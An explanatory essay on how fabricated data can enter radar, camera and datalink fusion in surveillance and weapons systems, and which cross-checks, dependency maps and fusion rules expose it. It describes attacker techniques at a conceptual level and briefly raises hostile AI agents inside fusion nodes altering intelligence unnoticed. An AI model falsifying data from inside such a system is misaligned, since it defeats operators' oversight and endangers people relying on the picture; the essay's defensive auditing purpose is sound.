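# Where fabricated sensor data enters a surveillance or weapons system, and which cross-checks can expose it

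## From sensor to screen: four places where false data can enter

Surveillance and weapons systems seldom rely on one sensor. An air defence network, a ship's bridge or a missile warning centre combines reports from radars, cameras and radio receivers into one picture, which an operator or a weapon acts on. People have more reason to trust that picture when the sensors agree. If two radars and a camera all report an aircraft in the same place, a fault in one of them is unlikely to be the explanation. Fabricated data is harder to rule out this way, because whoever invented or altered a report may well know about the other sensors. Whether comparing sensors would expose the forgery depends mostly on where the false data enters.

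Operators routinely check one sensor against another. In MeriTalk's *National Capital Region Security Cameras Get AI Upgrade*, an Air Force master sergeant who works on the air defence of Washington, D.C. describes pointing a camera at a location when the radar data there is doubtful. This check now relies partly on software, because the newer cameras use machine learning to help air battle managers identify flying objects, according to Hanscom Air Force Base's *DOD Will Deploy AI-Enabled Detection System to Monitor D.C. Airspace*.

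### The path of one aircraft

Suppose an aircraft flies into airspace covered by both a radar and an infrared camera. The radar's antenna sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. Software in the radar controller then turns the echoes into detections and tracks them over time. *RadArnomaly* (Cohen, Levy and colleagues, 2021) describes the controller's output as a stream of plots, each a record of one detected object at one moment. The plots in its data came from four real radar systems and had 28 fields, including one that marks whether the object counts as hostile. A forger may be able to change that field in a real aircraft's plots instead of inventing an aircraft.

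The infrared camera detects the aircraft's heat. On its own, it gives the aircraft's direction but not its distance. The radar and the camera are two sources. A source is one sensor together with the processing used only for that sensor.

Datalinks carry the reports from the sensors to the fusion node, and from the fusion node to command posts. They consist of communication paths and equipment, such as cables, radio channels and network switches.

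The fusion node is the computer or software that combines data from several sources into one picture. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) includes data association and state estimation among the tasks of data fusion. In data association, the node determines whether the radar's plot and the camera's detection belong to the same aircraft. In state estimation, it uses both to estimate the aircraft's position and motion. The result is a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity.

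According to *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (Longo, Russo and colleagues, 2022), the automatic plotting aid on large ships acquires a target only if it persists for 5 out of 10 consecutive scans, and treats a tracked target as lost after 9 scans without a return. An attacker who wants to create a false track therefore has to keep up the deception over several scans.

A fusion node can also measure how well each report fits the track. If z is what a sensor reported, x̂ the combined estimate, and h(x̂) the reading that this estimate implies for that particular sensor, then the residual is

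r = z − h(x̂).

The residual is small when the sensor and the track agree and large when they don't, whether because of noise, a fault, a mistaken association or fabricated data.

Finally, display software draws the track on a screen. A weapon may take the same track directly, with no screen in between.

Some systems fuse data at a single central node. In others, several nodes each do some of the fusion and exchange their results. Central fusion gives the theoretically optimal estimate when the data is correctly aligned and associated and bandwidth is not a constraint, according to *Distributed Multisensor Data Fusion under Unknown Correlation and Data Inconsistency*, but the whole system can fail if the central node does.

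### Four entry points

An entry point is the place on this path where false data first appears. There are four: sensor, datalink, fusion node and display.

A forger can introduce false data at the sensor by sending a false signal to the antenna from outside or by altering the sensor's software from inside. *Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* (2022) considers an outside attacker who forges ADS-B messages, the position reports that aircraft broadcast, to make nonexistent aircraft appear on the controllers' display. Cohen and colleagues assume an inside attack, in which an adversary has compromised the radar controller, either remotely or through the supply chain before delivery, and changes the data before it leaves the radar.

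They also assume an adversary who enters at the datalink by getting onto the radar's network, for instance by swapping a switch for a malicious one. False data that enters at the fusion node appears in the track itself, while false data that enters at the display leaves the track correct and changes only what the screen shows. Longo and colleagues mention a 2017 test in which a consulting firm reached a ship's radar workstation and deleted targets from its display.

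*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025), a study of fusion among cooperating agents, groups the threats more broadly, into sensing, communication and computation. The fusion node and the display both count as computation in that scheme, but they should be treated separately because different comparisons expose false data in each.

Someone who forges data at one sensor must make it consistent with channels they do not control. At the fusion node or the display, the reports have already been combined, so a forger there can make them agree. A forger on a datalink can be in either position, depending on how many sources the link carries.

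*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, concludes that sensor fusion makes simple signal injection harder, but that a well-designed input can still corrupt the result. Its example is an attack on software that combines readings from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer to measure tilt. Those three sensors usually sit within centimetres of one another. Radars on separate hills are a harder target, but a designer has to establish how much harder for the particular system.

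### One false aircraft, three sensors

In this invented example, Radar B stands 20 km due south of Radar A. A forger wants the operators to believe that an aircraft is flying through what is actually empty sky. The false aircraft first appears 15 km east of Radar A, at an altitude of 3 km, and flies west at 200 metres per second. An infrared camera stands 10 km due south of the point where it first appears.

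If the aircraft were real, geometry would determine each source's reading. The table lists these readings without noise; they are the values of h in the formula above. Distances are measured along the ground, and bearings clockwise from north.

| Source | First appearance | Ten seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Radar A | 15.0 km, bearing 90° | 13.0 km, bearing 90° |
| Radar B | 25.0 km, bearing 37° | 23.9 km, bearing 33° |
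| Infrared camera | bearing 0°, 17° above the horizon | bearing 349°, 16° above the horizon |

If the false data enters at Radar A, the forger supplies only the top row of the table. Radar B has no echo at 25 km, and the camera has no heat source at 17° above the horizon. Comparing Radar A with either of them reveals the problem, provided that the other source had a clear view of the spot. Checking Radar A's own recordings would not help, because the false echo is already in them. The mismatch is useful only if someone acts on it, since a fusion node that opens tracks on a single radar's plots will display the aircraft anyway. To get past the comparison, the forger must also reach the other two sources and keep all three rows consistent as the false aircraft moves.

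Now move the forger to the datalink. If the link carries only Radar A's reports, Radar B and the camera contradict the forgery exactly as before, and there is a further check: the radar site can compare what it sent with what arrived. If one link carries all three sources, the forger can write all three rows. The fusion node then compares three reports, finds that they match, and forms a confident track. Only a comparison with the records at the sensor sites, or with some source that does not use the link, would reveal the forgery. (Authenticating the messages may prevent it, if the forger does not hold the keys.)

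Ships are a practical example of the risk from a shared link. Longo and colleagues describe a typical bridge where radar, compass, positioning equipment and the receiver for other ships' identification messages share one Ethernet network, and the two standard protocols have no authentication. In simulation, their attack altered the radar image and then generated consistent data for the other navigation equipment. The researchers point out that an attacker must also account for what the crew can see through the window, the only one of these sources that does not use the network.

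Forging data is easier at the fusion node, because the forger doesn't need to produce believable echoes or heat sources, or work out any row of the table. The forger creates a track and attaches a note saying that Radar A, Radar B and the camera all contributed. The operator then reads that three sensors confirm the aircraft, although all three are correctly reporting an empty sky. Comparisons inside the node can't expose the false track, since the forger controls what the node reports about them. A direct readout can, because it shows the operator one sensor's data without passing it through the fusion node. In this case, the camera's own picture would be enough, as would a record of the incoming reports kept somewhere the node cannot alter.

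Fusion remains vulnerable when it is distributed across sensor nodes. In *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (2026), neighbouring nodes exchange tracks and each node fuses what it receives. The study's attacker controls one node's communications and replaces its tracks with false ones, which corrupt the neighbours' fusion. The attacker also reads what the neighbours send, and so learns the paths of targets that the compromised node cannot detect itself.

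The last place false data can enter is the display. Here the sensors and the fusion node are correct, and the false aircraft appears only on the screen. Comparing the screen with the node's track list, viewed through other software, reveals the forgery. A second console helps only if the forger has not altered it too. The camera picture that exposed the fusion node may be worthless here if the same display software draws it. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, recommends a separate communication channel for validating data from the primary one. To expose a forged display, that separation has to extend to whatever shows the data to the operator.

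The same reasoning applies to forgeries that hide or move a real aircraft. The MATE study calls these false negatives and translated detections, and lists them alongside invented aircraft. To hide an aircraft at the sensors, an attacker must suppress it in every source that covers it, but at the fusion node the attacker only has to delete one track. A hidden aircraft is also harder for the defender to catch, because an empty patch of screen gives the operator no reason to check the camera.

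### Jamming, error and decoys

Three other things put a wrong picture in front of an operator, and each calls for a different response.

Jamming takes information away. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) defines it by its purpose of preventing or reducing an enemy's effective use of the electromagnetic spectrum. Its glossary has a separate term, electromagnetic intrusion, for inserting energy into transmission paths to deceive operators or cause confusion. Intrusion is the glossary's closest term to fabrication, but it covers only forgeries that arrive as electromagnetic energy. MITRE's *Denial of View* (2020) describes the counterpart of jamming in computer systems, where an adversary blocks status reports instead of falsifying them. An operator who expects data may notice that it has stopped, but according to the entry, the gap can look like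 a temporary communication failure. The entry lists no standard method of detection.

False data can enter a system by mistake, without a forger. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The paper gives this as an example of the risks of combining disparate data and mentions no forger. The false missile warnings at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, in 1979 and 1980 were also errors. An error may look exactly like a fabrication on the screen, but only a forger can adapt to the checks. A forger who knows that operators compare Radar A with Radar B will try to make the two agree. A check that has worked well against faults may therefore be untested against forgery.

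A physical decoy can produce a false conclusion from accurate sensor data. The Joint Chiefs' glossary defines chaff as thin metallic strips that reflect radar echoes to cause confusion. Because the echoes are genuine, Radar A and Radar B may agree perfectly. Comparing the radar site's log with the fusion node's input will reveal nothing, because no one has altered the data. A sensor that works on different physics can help expose the decoy. For example, an infrared camera would detect no hot engine where the radars report an aircraft.

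### Who might forge the data

An outsider is someone without credentials in the system, such as a person with a radio transmitter near an air traffic antenna or an intruder who breaks into a network.

The MATE study notes that attackers who manipulate agents as insiders bypass public key infrastructure, the system of cryptographic keys by which a receiver verifies who sent a message. A valid signature proves only that the holder of a key signed the report, and an insider already holds a valid key.

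An AI with network access but no role in the system is an intruder, perhaps a faster one than most. An AI with a role, such as associating reports at the fusion node or summarising tracks for the operator, is an insider. Frank Bradley, the US special operations commander, told the American outlet Defense One that a key challenge is protecting databases and intelligence systems from future hostile AI agents that alter information unnoticed from inside, according to a summary in RBC-Ukraine's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*. The summary gives no case in which this has happened. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once operations depend on it. That seems about right for someone auditing a cross-check,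 who should ask the same questions about an AI at the fusion node as about a human administrator there, namely what it can write and who can see the sensor data without going through it.

### What a cross-check can establish

A cross-check compares two or more sources to see whether they report the same thing. If they disagree, either a source is wrong or the assumption that they should all have reported the object is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025), a benchmark for tracking drones under spoofing, raises a warning when the radar indicates a spoofed target and no ADS-B broadcast corroborates it. But a real drone without a working transmitter would also have no matching broadcast.

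Attackers may even want the disagreement. MITRE's *Spoof Reporting Message* points out that false reports can make operators think other errors are occurring. An attacker who cannot hide a real aircraft might instead try to make the radar that detected it look broken.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because it is evidence of what is really there only if the sources could have disagreed. In the case above, Radar B must cover the spot where Radar A reports the aircraft. It must be able to detect such an aircraft if one is there, and to return nothing if none is. Its report must also reach the comparison by a route that the forger does not control. The label-hijacking attack relies on a gap in coverage, since it assumes that the sensors' fields of view overlap only partly, so that the target passes through a blind region. A forger on the shared datalink or at the fusion node controls the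 route. The probability of false agreement therefore depends on what the sources share, which an operator cannot determine by counting the sensors on the screen.

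## How to find what supposedly independent sources share

Two radars on separate hills, built by different manufacturers, may get their clock time from the same satellites and their software updates from the same server. The satellites and the server are shared components, which are anything that two or more sources depend on before their data reaches the person or program that compares it. An intruder who controls a shared component may be able to falsify several sources at once, which is called a common-mode compromise. An auditor can judge how exposed a system is by mapping its components in a fixed order and then working out the smallest number an intruder would need to control.

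### Drawing the map

An analyst can find what the sources share by first mapping every component between the physical event, such as an aircraft in flight, and the person who decides how to respond. For a radar, these are the antenna, the radar controller, the cables and switches of the datalink, the fusion node, the display software and the screen. The map should also include people, because a soldier at the radar site who reads out reports over a telephone can misread them or make them up. The analyst then marks every component that handles data from more than one source.

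The next step is to add hidden dependencies, which are components that can change what a source reports even though the source's data never passes through them. A network diagram may not show them, so it helps to ask what each component already on the map needs in order to work, who can change it and where its software came from.

Supposedly independent sensors may share a time source, for example. A clock error of one second misplaces an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second by 200 metres. If only the radar's clock is wrong, the radar and the camera will disagree about where the aircraft is. If both take their time from satellite signals and someone falsifies those signals, both may be wrong by the same amount, in which case comparing them won't reveal the error.

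Software creates similar links. Two radars may use the same library to turn echoes into detections, and an update server may be able to install altered code on both. One administrator's credentials may give access to the radar controllers, the fusion node and the consoles. A shared AI model also belongs on the map. If the program that classifies radar echoes and the program that recognises aircraft in camera images both rely on one model, tampering with that model affects both, as does any blind spot it already has.

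Nuclear engineers have looked for such links for decades, because a reactor's backup pumps are of little use if they all fail together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Those four factors also make a decent checklist for sensors. I would expect a sensor auditor to overlook maintenance, because a wiring plan wouldn't show that one contractor services every radar with the same laptop.

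### The smallest set of components

The last step is to find the smallest set of components someone would have to control to falsify every source the operator can consult, such as a screen or a telephone.

Suppose a radar, a camera and a radio detector that picks up transmissions from aircraft all feed one server, called the fusion node, and the operator sees its output on one screen. An attacker who controls either the server or the screen can then fabricate data that appears to come from all three sensors.

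Suppose a telephone line is added from the radar site to the operator. Someone who controls only the server can still put a false aircraft on the screen, but cannot stop the radar crew from reporting an empty sky. To falsify both the display and the crew's report, the intruder needs the server or the screen, and also the telephone line or the radar, so the smallest set grows to two. The table shows the effect of further changes.

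| Arrangement | Smallest number | One such set |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, one server, one screen | 1 | Server |
| The same, plus a telephone line from the radar site | 2 | Server and telephone line |
| A second telephone line from the same radar site | 2 | Server and radar |
| Separate telephone lines from the radar and camera sites | 3 | Server, radar and camera |
| The same, but one administrator account controls the server and both lines | 1 | Administrator account |

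The second line from the radar site adds no independent evidence, because both lines report what the same radar shows. The administrator account in the last row eliminates all the gains.

Larger systems are hard to judge by eye, but a result from graph theory helps. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that if no direct line joins two points of a network, the smallest number of intermediate points whose removal would cut every path between them equals the largest number of paths between them, no two of which share an intermediate point. On the map, the two end points are the aircraft and the operator, and the intermediate points are the components.

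If two paths have no component in common, an intruder must compromise at least one component on each. If no two separate paths exist, some single component must lie on every path. The second fact is more useful to an auditor, because it makes it worth searching until that component is found.

Menger's theorem concerns removing components, whereas an intruder controls them. The minimum number of components is the same in both cases as long as every component on a path can alter the data that passes through it. A switch that only forwards signed messages may be able to block them but not change them. When checking for fabrication, the auditor can leave that switch off the map but must add whoever holds the signing keys.

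When sources have hidden dependencies, the number of fully separate paths may differ from the number of components an intruder must compromise to falsify every view. Suppose the operator has a screen, a telephone and a radio. An administrator account can falsify the screen and the telephone, an update server can falsify the telephone and the radio, and a maintenance contractor can falsify the radio and the screen. Every pair of views shares a component, so the number of fully separate paths is one. But no single component reaches all three views, so an intruder needs two. Counting separate paths therefore gives a safe minimum for the number of components an intruder needs, but may underestimate it.

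To find exactly how few components could falsify every view, an analyst can list everything that could falsify each one, including hidden dependencies. They then check whether any single component appears on every list, then whether every list includes at least one component from some pair, and so on with larger groups. A computer can immediately check all 780 pairs in a map with 40 components.

Even the exact number makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because it is based on the assumptions that the operator uses every view and that one unfalsified view will stop the operator from believing the others. An operator who trusts the screen over the telephone again depends on one component. An empty screen also gives the operator no reason to telephone the radar site, so the radar crew would have to call unprompted to expose a deleted aircraft.

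### How much agreement is worth

The smallest set shows how many components an intruder needs to compromise, but estimating how much an operator should believe the sensors when they agree requires some probability.

Let n be the number of sources, and p the chance that any one of them falsely reports an aircraft at a given place and time. Let c be the chance that an intruder controls a shared component and is using it to show an aircraft there. False agreement can come about in two ways. With probability c, the intruder makes all the sources agree. With probability 1 − c, there is no such intruder, and the sources agree falsely only if each makes its own error. If those errors are independent, the chance of this is p multiplied by itself n times. The total probability of false agreement is therefore

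c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

Suppose each of three sources has a probability p = 0.01 of giving the same false report independently, and an intruder has a probability c = 0.001 of falsifying all three. Without the intruder, the chance of false agreement is one in a million. With the intruder, it is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from c.

To see how this affects an operator's belief, suppose each sensor detects a real aircraft 95% of the time, and an aircraft is present on 1 in 10,000 occasions. In ten million occasions, there will be 1,000 real aircraft, and all three sensors will detect about 857 of them (0.95³ is 0.857). The sky will be empty on the other 9,999,000 occasions, when independent errors will produce about 10 false agreements and the intruder will produce about 10,000.

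An operator who ignores c compares 857 true agreements with 10 false ones and concludes that the aircraft is real with about 99% probability. Including c raises the number of false agreements to about 10,010 and lowers the probability to about 8%, even though the sensors are equally good in both calculations.

The next table shows how much adding another sensor would help, by repeating the calculation for different numbers of sensors behind the same shared component.

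| Sensors, all agreeing | Belief if c is ignored | Belief if c is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 47% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 99% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 7.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.6% |

Agreement from a third sensor adds almost no confidence that the aircraft is real. Each further sensor that agrees slightly lowers confidence, because ten sensors seldom all detect a real aircraft, while an intruder can make ten agree as easily as three.

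A telephone call does far more. Suppose the operator rings the radar crew each time the three sensors agree, and the chance that an intruder also controls the telephone line is 0.001. Of the 10,000 or so agreements that the intruder produced, the crew will confirm about 110: 100 because the radar happens to be making its own error, and 10 because the line is compromised too. The crew will also confirm the 10 that arose from independent errors, since the radar was wrong in those. Belief rises to 857 out of 977, or about 88%, without any new sensor. (If one set of credentials controls both the server and the telephone line, the call achieves much less.)

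### Where the number c might come from

All of this depends on c, which nobody knows well, and it would be easy to defend any value from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. In the example with three sensors, belief falls to under 1% if c is 1 in 100, but is 46% if c is 1 in 10,000 and 89% if c is 1 in 100,000.

Reliability engineers face a related problem with ordinary breakdowns, and the simplest tool they use is the beta-factor model. Suppose each component fails with probability q, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that affects the whole group. The chance that a common cause disables everything is then

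βq.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the model assumes all the components in a group fail when the common cause occurs, and that it neglects multiple independent failures. The chance of total failure therefore doesn't depend on the number of components. If q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, that chance is 0.001 for either three components or thirty. This is the value of c in the example above, and it implies only that one failure in ten has a shared cause.

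Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but that estimate should not be applied to intruders, because intruders choose when to act. An intruder may control a server for a year and use it once. The value of c therefore combines the chance that someone has control with the chance that they would choose this moment to fabricate this aircraft. The chance that they would choose this moment probably rises in a crisis, which is also when operators rely most on agreement between sources.

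Testing cannot settle the matter either. If no false agreement occurs in N independent trials, its rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that c is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 clean trials, and even those would reveal little about an intruder who was waiting to act. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

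It makes sense to calculate with several values of c and see whether the decision changes. In the example, an operator who wants 90% confidence before acting needs c below about 1 in 120,000. If nobody responsible for the system would vouch that c is that low, agreement among the three sensors is not enough reason to act.

### Programs written separately that fail together

The term pⁿ in the formula also assumes that the sources' own errors are independent when nobody is tampering with a shared component. People usually justify this by pointing out that different teams built the sources. The best-known test of that argument used a missile-defence program.

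In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Much of the method's appeal rests on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a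 reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 inputs with more than one failure. The difference is about 100 standard deviations.

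About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The programmers had never met, but they misunderstood the same mathematics. The researchers believed that no ambiguity in the specification caused these mistakes.

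The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose the method, and some of his former students. They said that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small, and that a later UCLA study had got different results. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the UCLA study had counted faults in the code and had never tested statistically whether the failures were independent. They added that its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. They also cited a NASA-led experiment in which one of the critics had taken part, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used twenty programs from four universities, and their failures were not independent either.

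I find the reply convincing on independence, although the critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines differ from a working air defence system. Knight and Leveson had conceded this and limited their conclusion to the program they tested. They also did not claim that voting was useless. Their programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, while groups of three with a majority vote failed only 0.4 times. That is a large improvement, but far smaller than the usual calculation predicts, since it assumes independent failures and would give a rate of about 0.01.

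In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 different models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

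Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, which is a more worrying result for anyone who buys from several vendors. The most common mistake was again geometrical. When asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

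Majority voting still helped, as it had in 1986. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. But the worst group failed 419 times, which is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs in each of the three languages failed together. Voting removed errors made by only one program in a group, but not the errors that programs shared.

Ron and colleagues tested programs written by AI agents, not AI models interpreting sensor data, and they generated only one program per combination of agent, model and language. Still, the result is reason enough to put AI on the dependency map even where the vendors differ. The researchers list shared training data and related models among the possible confounders in their experiment. Such an overlap would help a forger, because if two classifiers make the same mistake on the same input, the forger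 can fool both by finding that input, without breaking into anything.

An auditor can use the same method by running the programs behind two sources on the same large set of test inputs and counting how often each fails and how often both fail on the same input. If each fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a million inputs should produce about one joint failure. Fifty joint failures would show that the programs have something in common, even if it has not yet been identified.

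### One report counted twice

Sometimes two agreeing reports are one report that arrived by two routes. A radar may send its estimate of an aircraft's position straight to a command post and also to a neighbouring site, which passes it on to the same post. If the command post treats the two as separate observations, it counts the same evidence twice.

The effect on the track is easy to calculate. An estimate's variance is its expected squared error, so a smaller variance means a more confident estimate. The usual rule for combining two independent estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ adds their reciprocals:

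1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂.

With two estimates of variance 4, this gives 1/P = 1/4 + 1/4, so the combined variance P is 2. That reduction is correct if the errors are independent, but if the second estimate is a copy of the first, it adds no information and the variance should still be 4. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same point with two estimates of variance 1, which appear to give a combined variance of 0.5.

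In a network of fusion nodes, the error can grow with each exchange. Suppose two nodes hold the same estimate with variance 4, and each combines the other's copy with its own as if it were independent. The calculated variance falls to 2 after the first exchange, 1 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The two estimates always match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Sources can share information without being exact copies. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a study of drones that share tracks, attributes the hidden correlation between estimates to shared prior assumptions, overlapping observations, common models of how targets move, and relaying. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) write in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that in large networks it quickly becomes impossible to keep track of which sensor extracted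 which information.

Double counting gives a forger extra influence without the need to tamper with a second source. If a false report with variance 4 goes round the loop until its variance appears to be 0.5, an honest report with variance 4 that arrives afterwards receives only a ninth of the weight. It would have received half if the node had counted the false report once.

Where the network has no loops, a node can often work out what it has already received from a neighbour and take it out before combining. Where that is impossible, covariance intersection is the cautious remedy. For a single quantity, such as distance along a line, the rule is

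1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The combined estimate x̂ uses the same weights:

x̂ = P(ωx̂₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x̂₂/P₂).

The two weights add up to one, so the rule never counts more than one report's worth of evidence. With two estimates of variance 4, it gives 1/P = 1/4 for any ω, so the variance remains 4. For positions in two or three dimensions, the variances become matrices and the rule keeps the same form. The node then sets ω to minimize the combined uncertainty.

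The guarantee, as Forsling and colleagues state it, is that if neither input understates its own uncertainty, the combined estimate will not either, however strongly the two inputs are correlated. According to Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, no other rule gives a tighter bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation, though this may not hold for three or more.

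Covariance intersection gives pessimistic estimates, according to *State Estimation* (2026), because it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use whatever is independent. For example, combining two independent radars, each with variance 4, should give a variance of 2, but covariance intersection gives 4. The loss is smaller when the sensors have different weaknesses. If a radar measures distance precisely and a camera measures direction precisely, covariance intersection can still produce a better position estimate than either alone.

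A forger can also exploit the guarantee's condition by sending a false report that understates its own uncertainty. Forsling and colleagues work through a one-dimensional case with variances of 1 and 4. Setting ω to 1 gives the smallest combined variance, so the node adopts the more confident estimate and discards the other. If the confident estimate is forged, the honest one has no influence on the track. Covariance intersection therefore protects against counting a report twice, but a designer who adopts it still needs a way to check the accuracy each source claims.

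## False data at the sensor: keeping several channels consistent

Suppose Radar A, Radar B and the infrared camera share no component, and a forger has taken over Radar A alone. The false data passes a cross-check only if it fits the readings from Radar B and the camera, which the forger cannot change and may not know.

### What the readings have to match

In the earlier example, the false aircraft first appears 15 km east of Radar A and 10 km north of the camera, and flies west at 200 metres per second. Even if the forger could feed false signals to all three sensors, they would have to match more than the distances and bearings. Geometry also fixes the following values for each sensor.

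| | Radar A | Radar B | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed towards the sensor | 196 m/s | 119 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Growth of the echo in ten seconds | 73% | 20% | No echo |
| Part of the aircraft facing the sensor | Nose | Front left | Left side |

Many radars measure an object's speed towards them from the change in the echo's frequency. A false echo therefore needs the right frequency as well as the right delay. It also needs the right strength, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. If the two radars are identical, Radar A's first echo should be about seven times as strong as Radar B's. This figure doesn't allow for an aircraft reflecting differently from the nose than from the side.

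The camera records an aircraft's apparent size, but not its distance or closing speed. Seen from the side at 10 km, an airliner 35 metres long spans about 0.2°, a little over a third of the full moon's width. A smaller warm spot at that distance would suggest a smaller aircraft.

A forger must also account for when each radar sweeps past the aircraft. If each antenna turns once every four seconds, the aircraft moves 800 metres between sweeps. If Radar B sweeps past it two seconds after Radar A, Radar B should find it 400 metres further west. A forger who gives both radars the same position at those two moments is off by 400 metres.

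A real aircraft must also have taken off somewhere, and one of the radars should have picked it up near the edge of its coverage. A track that begins or ends in midair, well inside that coverage, is suspicious.

A system can check these things only if it keeps the data. If the radars send the fusion node only positions, the node cannot compare echo strengths. A designer should therefore list what each source measures and what it sends.

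A forger who controls only Radar A cannot supply the other two sets of readings. The forger can still place the false aircraft where the other sensors have no view, such as behind a ridge, or alter a real aircraft's data in a way that their readings would not reveal. Both options require some knowledge of those sensors.

### The advantage of reporting last

An attacker fabricating sensor data benefits most from knowing what the uncompromised sensors have just reported. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2014) analyses how much this knowledge helps. In its model, several sensors measure the same quantity, such as a vehicle's speed, and take turns reporting it over a network that all of them can read. The controller turns each reading into an interval wide enough to contain the true value if the sensor is working properly.

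The controller then combines the intervals using a method Keith Marzullo published in 1990. It assumes that at most f of the n intervals are wrong and finds every point that lies in at least n − f of them. The combined interval runs from the smallest such point to the largest. The controller rejects any sensor whose interval does not touch the combined one.

Suppose three sensors measure a true speed of 10.5, and the controller allows for one wrong interval. The first honest sensor reports 9 to 11 and the second reports 10 to 14. The attacker controls the third sensor, whose interval is 2 wide, and reports last. By choosing 12 to 14, the attacker stretches the combined interval to 10 to 14, which is 4 wide with a midpoint of 12. The controller rejects none of the sensors because all three of their intervals overlap the combined one.

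If the attacker had reported first, sending 12 to 14 would have risked detection, because the second honest sensor might have reported 7 to 11, which also contains the true speed. The combined interval would then have been 9 to 11, and the controller would have rejected the attacker's sensor.

Ivanov and colleagues used simulations to compare the orders in which sensors can report. With three sensors, one of them under attack, and intervals 5, 11 and 17 wide, the combined interval averaged 10.8 wide when the most precise sensor reported first and 13.6 when the least precise did. Across all the combinations they tried, starting with the least precise sensor never gave a narrower average interval.

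In a simulation, a convoy of small ground robots travelled at 10 miles per hour. Each robot estimated its speed from satellite positioning, a camera and two wheel sensors, and an attacker could control one of the four at a time. When the least precise sensor reported first, the combined speed interval extended above the upper safety limit of 10.5 mph in 17.4% of runs and below the lower limit of 9.5 mph in 17.7%. When the most precise sensor reported first, neither happened. With a random order, each happened in about 6% of runs.

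The order in which sensors report matters because precise sensors give an attacker more power. Ivanov and colleagues prove that corrupting the sensors with the widest intervals makes the worst case no worse than with no attack, while corrupting those with the narrowest can produce the largest error possible for that number of corrupted sensors. If the precise sensors report first, an attacker who controls one has to send a false reading before seeing the later ones. Ivanov and colleagues add that a sensor known to be hard to falsify should report last.

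This attacker wants to make a measurement less certain, a more modest aim than inventing an aircraft, but listening first should help with both. Some surveillance networks send the combined picture back to the sensor sites to help them find targets. A forger inside one of those radars would then receive, with every update, the picture that the false data has to match.

### The residual test

Marzullo's method needs only the limits of each sensor's error. Many fusion nodes use a fuller model, in which the true state of the world determines what every sensor should report. In its linear form the model is

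z = Hx + e.

Here x is the true state, such as an aircraft's position, z is the list of readings, and e is the noise. The matrix H converts a state into the readings it should produce, as h does in the earlier formula for the residual.

The node chooses the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. When all the sensors are equally precise, this usually means the least-squares estimate,

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz.

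The node then calculates the residuals, r = z − Hx̂, and sums their squares. If the total exceeds a threshold, the node raises an alarm. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they will accept.

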